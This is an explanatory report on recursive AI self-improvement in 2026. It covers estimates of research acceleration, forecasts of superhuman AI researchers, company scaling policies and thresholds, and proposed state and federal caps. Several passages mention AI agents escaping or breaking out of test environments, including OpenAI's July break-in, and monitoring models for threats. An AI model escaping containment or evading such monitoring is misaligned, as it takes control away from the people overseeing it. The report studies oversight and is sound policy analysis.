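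AI must meet two conditions to keep accelerating its own development. It must take over human tasks fast enough. It must also become efficient enough for a fixed amount of compute to run more AI researchers, since otherwise the same number would be spread over more tasks. In Tadepalli's simulations, which draw each input at random from its plausible range, AI met both conditions 49% of the time, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. When AI fell short, it was usually because efficiency improved too slowly.

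The model's treatment of human work is probably too optimistic. It assumes that the longer a task takes a person, the harder it is for AI, but deciding which of two projects to fund may take a person five minutes and still be beyond any current AI system. METR's tasks are also easy to check, unlike much of what people still do in AI laboratories. And the model covers only the compute that runs AI researchers, so it leaves out the bottleneck in experiments.

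Cunningham and colleagues ask how much a better model raises research productivity, without dividing research into tasks. They measure models by Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. If software gets 1% more efficient, a new model scores about 0.065 points higher. For the loop to keep going, those 0.065 points must raise research productivity by at least 1%, or about 15% per point. This assumes an r of 1, and a higher r would lower the required percentage.

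The best evidence was a fourfold gain reported by Anthropic's staff over a period in which Claude models improved by 16 points. That is 9% per point, compounded, and even this was thought to be an overestimate. At 15% per point, the gain would have been about ninefold. The conclusion in September 2026 was that the loop was not yet sustaining itself but was getting stronger.

### From doubled progress to tenfold labor

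Two months later, METR estimated that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, and Cotra inferred a labor uplift of about ten from that estimate. The table shows how much her answer changes if the assumption behind one of her three steps is wrong.

| Step | Assumption | Result | If the assumption is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| From overall progress to better methods | Better methods used to supply about half of progress, and growing training compute the rest | Methods must improve 2 to 3 times as fast | If methods supplied three-quarters, 2.3 times is enough |
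| From methods to labor | Labor and compute for experiments matter equally | Labor must rise 4 to 9 times | If labor counts for only a third, the range is 8 to 27 times |
| From then to now | Months of fast progress have used up the easier ideas | About 10 times | If AI began to help only recently, 4 to 9 times |

A tenfold uplift achieves more than ten times as many staff would, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Cotra compares it to a time warp in which researchers live through ten days while everyone else lives through one. She doubts that any amount of hiring could have given Anthropic the same speed-up.

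The third step bears most on whether the speed-up feeds on itself. Suppose that research input used to double every year, through hiring and more compute, and this was just enough to keep progress steady. At twice the pace, ideas also get harder to find twice as fast, so research input has to double every six months. Hiring and new compute still supply one doubling a year, so AI must supply the other. If the benefit from AI stopped growing, progress would gradually slow to its old pace. If progress instead stayed at twice its old pace for several years, that would show that AI's contribution was still growing, but it would not show an explosion.

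The doubling is also evidence against the most severe compute bottlenecks. If better methods are arriving two to three times as fast, and compute for experiments is growing no faster than before, then ρ is unlikely to be as low as −1, because at that value the pace can never more than double. A value of −0.4 would still fit if the labor uplift were between 5 and 22.

Cotra's figure of ten is close to the ninefold gain that Cunningham and colleagues' threshold would have required. But Anthropic's newest models score higher than the ones in that calculation, so the threshold has risen, and labor is only one of the inputs to research. It therefore isn't clear that the loop has passed the threshold.

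### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. Five days after METR's report, the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. The group says a company has such an AI when it would rather dismiss all its human researchers and keep the AI than employ the world's best researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

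From METR's estimates of the doubling and of AI's share in it, they worked out that AI is making progress about 1.7 times as fast. They then used several methods to predict the date:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labor uplift that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of work that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
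| Extend the rising gain in research from each point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Davidson, assuming that software alone can sustain the acceleration | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their own large model in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. Some rely on what Anthropic's staff say about their own productivity, which people judge poorly. The last method bases its forecast on runs that were very unlikely under its own model. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of that model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Whatever made the model wrong about November could also make it wrong about 2027. When Lifland and colleagues also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the predicted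 dates moved later.

The group had previously erred in the other direction, by predicting faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. The scenario had the best model solving 85% of the problems in one programming test by mid-2025, but the real figure was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, though, grew slightly faster than predicted. The original graph of time horizons also contained an error. Progress was 66% as fast as on that graph, but 104% as fast as in a central run of the model behind it.

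By August the forecasts were later than the scenario's and differed widely. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave median dates of January 2030 (Lifland), November 2027 (Kokotajlo) and January 2029 (Halstead) for an "automated coder", a less demanding milestone. It is reached when a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

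One of their methods shows why a single new estimate can move the date so much. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The gain had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. If the calculation starts in November 2026 with Cotra's figure of 10 for the speed-up, the gain only has to grow from 9 to 19, which takes about five months and gives April 2027. Nobody has measured the starting speed-up directly, and in this calculation it affects the date more than any of the method's assumptions about the future.

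### The case against an explosion

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that the idea of a mind redesigning itself is mistaken. In his view, intelligence is always suited to particular problems and surroundings, and most of what people can do depends on books, tools and institutions. No individual has designed a mind better than their own. Science does improve itself, since it produces the computers and instruments that later scientists use, but Chollet thought it progressed at a roughly constant rate even though the number of scientists grew exponentially. He thought this was because each field gets harder and researchers spend more of their time keeping up with one another.

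The philosopher David Thorstad argues more cautiously in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and that past trends mostly count against it. By the 2010s, keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Exponential growth in computing has also often produced only linear gains in performance, for instance in chess, so a program's efficiency could grow very quickly while its intelligence improves slowly.

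In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that an invention has to be turned into a product and people then have to reorganize their work around it, which takes years or decades however clever the invention is. They also argue that many skills depend on experience that a system can gain only by working in the world, no faster than events there unfold. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* similarly predicts that AI will become reliable at many tasks it used to manage only rarely, but won't transform whole fields, because the work will remain under largely the same constraints.

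The 2026 evidence counts most against Chollet's claim that self-improving systems don't accelerate in practice. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, and METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. An AI company also doesn't have to build a mind that improves itself in isolation, because its agents can use the same tools, records and colleagues as its researchers. But one doubling is a small part of what an intelligence explosion requires, and Chollet's point about surroundings still applies to problems where nobody can quickly check an answer.

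Thorstad's premise that ideas get harder to find has not been refuted. The growth model represents it as β, and the estimates of r don't show whether AI can overcome it. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is some evidence against Thorstad, but not the extraordinary evidence he asks for, because outsiders can't examine most of what METR relied on.

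His argument about intelligence is weaker than it first appears, because steady gains in performance can be very large if the exponential growth behind them is fast enough. Scores on Epoch AI's index do rise by a fixed amount each time effective compute doubles, much as he would expect. But at that rate, software a thousand times as efficient would add about 45 points, nearly three times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

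Narayanan and Kapoor's argument holds up better outside AI companies than inside them. A laboratory that builds a better coding agent can start using it the same day, without having to persuade a customer. Anthropic's researchers reorganized their work around such agents in little more than a year. But in a survey of more than 5,000 executives, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine out of ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

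Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration confined to narrow abilities is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI could then improve quickly at mathematics, programming and the easily checked parts of its own development while remaining slow to learn messier jobs. It might still discover a method that lets it learn those jobs as quickly. But if better judgment requires data that comes only from experience in the world, faster AI research alone won't produce it.

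## Limits set by companies and governments (2023–December 2026)

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic defined levels of model ability and the precautions each level would need. It promised to pause development as well as release if a model was about to reach a new level before the precautions were ready, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI policy research group GovAI. Company policies of this kind later became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

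Such a promise becomes harder to keep as the next level gets closer, because a company that stops then may lose its customers to a rival.

### What happened to the promise

Anthropic kept the promise for more than two years and then rewrote it. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a log of the changes. The table traces those that concern AI research.

| Version | Threshold for automated research | Anthropic's commitment |
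|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | None | Pause if the precautions for the next level of ability aren't ready |
| 2.0, October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development | Don't train or release models without adequate safeguards |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two thresholds: doing all entry-level research work, and dramatically speeding up progress | The same |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model that could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Carry out a company safety plan, and recommend stricter measures to the whole industry |
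| 3.4, July 2026 | AI that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers, or a doubled pace of progress that AI plausibly caused | The same as 3.0 |

Under the company plan, Anthropic will log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for threats, including from its own models. It will also fund ambitious security research, test its models' behaviour and publish regular risk reports. The recommendations go further by requiring a certain level of safety, whereas the plan mostly commits Anthropic to doing certain work. A developer whose AI has reached the threshold should be able to argue strongly that not even a powerful state could steal its models, that not even its own chief executive could misuse them to cause a catastrophe, and that the models themselves are unlikely to cause one. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

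Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that the total risk depends on every developer, so if a careful company paused while others went on, the least careful would set the pace of development. The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

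Critics object that the promise mattered most in that situation. Any company will take precautions that don't put it behind its rivals, so a promise to pause makes a difference only when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage. Anthropic's defenders can reply that the promise was never as firm as it sounded, because the company could always revise the policy, and earlier versions warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. That is a fair point about what Anthropic gave up, but it also means that outsiders should not have counted on the 2023 promise.

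Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it can still pause whenever it sees fit, and the policy adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. But any company is free to pause, and the promise was supposed to ensure that managers under commercial pressure would not decide whether to do so.

Anthropic still has some internal checks. Its board and its independent trust must both approve the risk report if the company concludes that AI like its own poses a high risk but wants to go ahead largely because its rivals' systems are dangerous too. That report must also compare Anthropic's precautions with its competitors'. At least 200 employees see the full text, and the company says it won't use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public.

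### Doubling the pace

The threshold for automated research is the one most relevant to self-improvement. Version 3.4 allows two ways of reaching it. Anthropic's models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or progress could show "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the pace it would expect without much help from AI. This must also be twice the fastest pace it has ever sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models.
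2. The automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause, as opposed to more staff or compute.
3. If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the pace of AI progress requires squaring the yearly gain. Suppose that in a normal year compute triples and models become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. At twice that pace, two years of progress would have to fit into one, which is a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Doubling the yearly gain to 18-fold would be only about 1.3 times the normal pace.

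Anthropic narrowed this definition in July to exclude cases where AI only offsets a slowdown, since the pace of progress might then stay level. For example, if ideas became so hard to find that progress would otherwise fall to half its old pace, AI could double that pace and the company would still be moving no faster than before. The threshold is supposed to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, and Anthropic concedes in the policy that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

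In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects laboratories to modify or sidestep a threshold they have technically crossed if nothing seems wrong. The July change fits that pattern because it made the threshold harder to reach when Anthropic was close to it. But Anthropic declared the threshold met just four months later, so if it intended the change as a way to avoid the threshold, it didn't use it that way.

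### Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold

In May, the outside reviewer METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version after the review.

The next report, in August, covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July and put the acceleration at less than double. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Both can be true because the threshold is an early warning. Most of the researchers involved at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed it by then.

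Events then moved quickly:

- On 2 November Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet the threshold. It also admitted that it had in the past failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.
- On 5 November METR published its estimate that the pace had roughly doubled.
- On 6 November Cotra wrote that, from her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already. She had no part in METR's assessment and did not see the unredacted version.
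- On 10 November Anthropic changed its prospectus again, to say that it had met the threshold.

In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compares successive versions of the prospectus. The last version bases the determination on Anthropic's overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, rather than on what it has observed in current models. In its report on the new Claude Mythos 5.2 a day earlier, Anthropic had said that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

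Counting expectations makes sense because benchmark scores reflect research that a company did months earlier. If better research methods take six months to show up in a finished model, a company that waits for the scores will act half a year late. If research is moving at double speed, the company will have made a year's worth of ordinary progress in those six months. But outsiders can't check expectations. Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them, and METR could not publish the forecasts it saw.

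The determination's legal meaning is uncertain even under Anthropic's own rules. The policy requires an outside review whenever a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the threshold. But Anthropic says its rate of progress has crossed the threshold, while its newest public model has not. The company told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

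### When Anthropic would still delay

An appendix to the policy describes three situations in which Anthropic accepts duties that depend on its competitors. The table's last column is a judgment about late 2026, not part of the policy.

| Situation | Anthropic's duty | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead | Probably not, with OpenAI so close |
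| All competitors with such models can strongly argue that they have contained the risk | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it does | Probably not, after OpenAI's accident in July |
| A competitor has a much better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying | Possibly |

The policy requires no delay if a competitor is close behind and its precautions are weak or unknown. This is the most dangerous situation, and it also seems to be the current one. The exception follows from Anthropic's belief that pausing alone would do no good in those conditions. It does no harm if that belief is right, but if the belief is wrong, the policy fails to require a delay when one would matter most.

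### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has a similar policy, the Preparedness Framework, which includes self-improvement as a risk category with two levels. Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. The table gives the levels from OpenAI's April 2025 version and Google DeepMind's September 2025 version.

| Company and level | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Strong security |
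| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman AI researcher, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Stop further development until OpenAI has defined adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past | Stronger security and a review of the case for safety |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Still stronger security and a similar review |

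OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November 2026, as High for self-improvement. The rating requires strong security, so that no one can steal the model and use it to speed up a rival programme. It doesn't limit how much OpenAI's own researchers use the model, so the company can comply fully and still automate its research as fast as it can.

Only the Critical level would stop development, and it is far above Anthropic's threshold. By Greenblatt's rough formula, progressing five times as fast would require a labor uplift of about 19, compared with 3.5 for progressing twice as fast. Two companies could therefore be making identical progress when one reports crossing its threshold and the other is still far from its own. Because the faster pace must also last for several months, a company would stop on this measure only after months of very fast progress. It might reach Critical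 sooner by the other route, which is developing a superhuman researcher.

All three companies leave themselves room to respond to competition. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI says so publicly and the change doesn't meaningfully add to the risk. Google DeepMind notes in its framework that one company's security does much less good if others don't match it. If each company bases its rules on what the others do, one careless developer could lead them all to loosen their rules.

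### What a pause did at OpenAI

OpenAI's pause in training after the July break-in shows that a leading developer can stop work at short notice, despite compute bills and competitors. But OpenAI stopped only part of the work, after an accident visible to outsiders. Research that gradually speeds up inside a laboratory may produce no such event, and then nobody outside would demand a pause.

Restrictions that OpenAI later placed on one model are a better guide to how well a lasting limit might work. They reportedly cut the model's compute use by 59%, but other work took up about 85% of the freed compute. If the model had been using 100 units, its use would have fallen to 41, and other work would have taken about 50 of the 59 units freed, leaving total use only about 9 units lower.

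A limit on a single model therefore does little to slow a company down, because chips are expensive and someone always has another use for them. It can still make the company safer if the restricted model is the one most likely to break out of its test environment and the work moves to a weaker or better-behaved one. Switching to a weaker model may also slow research by more than 9%, since a weaker model gets less done with the same compute. But some of the freed compute could go into training the restricted model's successor. To slow self-improvement reliably, a limit would have to cover all the compute a company uses for AI research.

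### Slowing down together

Anthropic argued in its June 2026 report on self-improvement that the world should have the option of slowing AI development in a coordinated way. Competing laboratories and governments would need a way to verify that everyone was complying, as governments do under some arms treaties. Anthropic said it would slow down if its rivals verifiably did the same. Brinsa writes that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and named AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI as his first concern.

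Anthropic has not slowed down on its own, for the reason it gave in February. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will act alone on only one part of a proposal called "Pacing the Frontier", letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic wants the rest to apply to the whole industry.

Verifying a limit on research would be difficult. Suppose a company has a million chips, of which 600,000 serve customers and 400,000 do research, and it agrees to halve the research. An inspector could count the chips, but a chip running a customer's coding agent looks the same from outside as one running a research agent, so the inspector would also need records of what the chips were doing. Anthropic's plan to log all its critical development work could supply such records, though Anthropic would have to show outsiders information it now hides from competitors.

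Some people think the companies should not wait for an agreement. In his reply to METR's report, Mowshowitz writes that "The labs could choose to stop." He also wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic to read the evidence that the company removed. A company that gave up its lead would prove that it took the danger seriously, and its employees might persuade governments more easily than people who stood to profit from continuing. Its rivals might also slow down if they had been racing mainly to keep up with it. But in the race model described earlier, a leader's departure removes the danger only if a single company remains, because two close rivals would keep racing, as OpenAI and Google would if Anthropic left.

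Others oppose slowing down at all. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic controls designed for superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, partly by concentrating it in a few hands. They would rather make society better able to withstand accidents and attacks. Pachocki's argument about defensive systems also counts against slowing down. Both arguments are stronger against a permanent ban than against a slowdown, because defenders need time to install what AI gives them, as do the institutions that Narayanan and Kapoor want to strengthen. If AI progress continues at twice its old pace, they will have half as long to prepare for each new generation.

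### California

California has gone further than the federal government. On 16 November 2026 the state sued OpenAI over the July break-in, which it says was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The court has not yet ruled on that claim. A victory for the state could make every developer more careful to prevent agents from escaping, but the suit concerns harm that has already happened and would not directly limit how quickly a company automates its research.

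Governor Gavin Newsom has proposed a more direct limit. In September he ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reports, and revived the idea of a "kill switch" from a bill that he had vetoed two years earlier. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release of 18 November, sets out the resulting recommendations:

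- The state would set basic safety standards for all AI companies.
- Independent experts would test models during training, development and use.
- In an emergency, the state could order a company to shut a model down immediately.
- The state could cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

None of these is law yet. Newsom had recently signed two related bills, one setting up a framework for organisations that independently check AI systems and the other creating a register of AI auditors. The bills could supply the inspectors a cap would need, but neither imposes a cap. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

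The cap might have little effect if the law copies the press release's definition of self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor "without human input". Anthropic says that AI does none of its research entirely without people, so the cap would not apply to it, even though the pace of its research has doubled. Other companies could avoid the cap by having one employee approve each new design. The recommendations also include transparency about automated research in general, which would at least let the state see how much of the work people still do.

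A California bill from Attorney General Rob Bonta and state senator Josh Becker would cap the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving laboratories can devote to recursive self-improvement, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), published on 7 December. The state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter, and independent experts would verify the companies' monthly safety reports.

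A cap on a company's total is harder to get around than a limit on one model, since moving the work to another model doesn't change the total. But if the cap is a percentage of the company's chips, the amount it allows grows as the company adds chips. Under a 20% cap, a company with a million chips can use 200,000 for self-improvement. If it doubles its chips in a year, it can use 400,000, unless the state lowers the cap to 10%, which the quarterly adjustments could do.

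Deciding what should count towards the cap is harder. A company might train a coding agent for its customers and then use the same agent in its own research. If the training counts, the cap limits an ordinary product, but if it doesn't, the company can avoid the cap for much of the work that leads to self-improvement.

### Congress

Newsom wants Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum. No federal law limits self-improving AI, but members of Congress have made two relevant proposals, which Transformer described in early December 2026. Neither would override stronger state laws.

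Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before they release an advanced model. But laboratories can use a model for research long before they release it, and METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic relied partly on models that the public had never seen. A company that was denied approval might still use the model internally, including to build the next one, although it would lose the sales that help pay for that work.

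The SAFE AI Act addresses the problem more directly. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for harm that their models unintentionally cause to others, and let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. But it is only a discussion draft, with one Republican supporter, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it in December 2026, those measures would begin in about June 2028. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.
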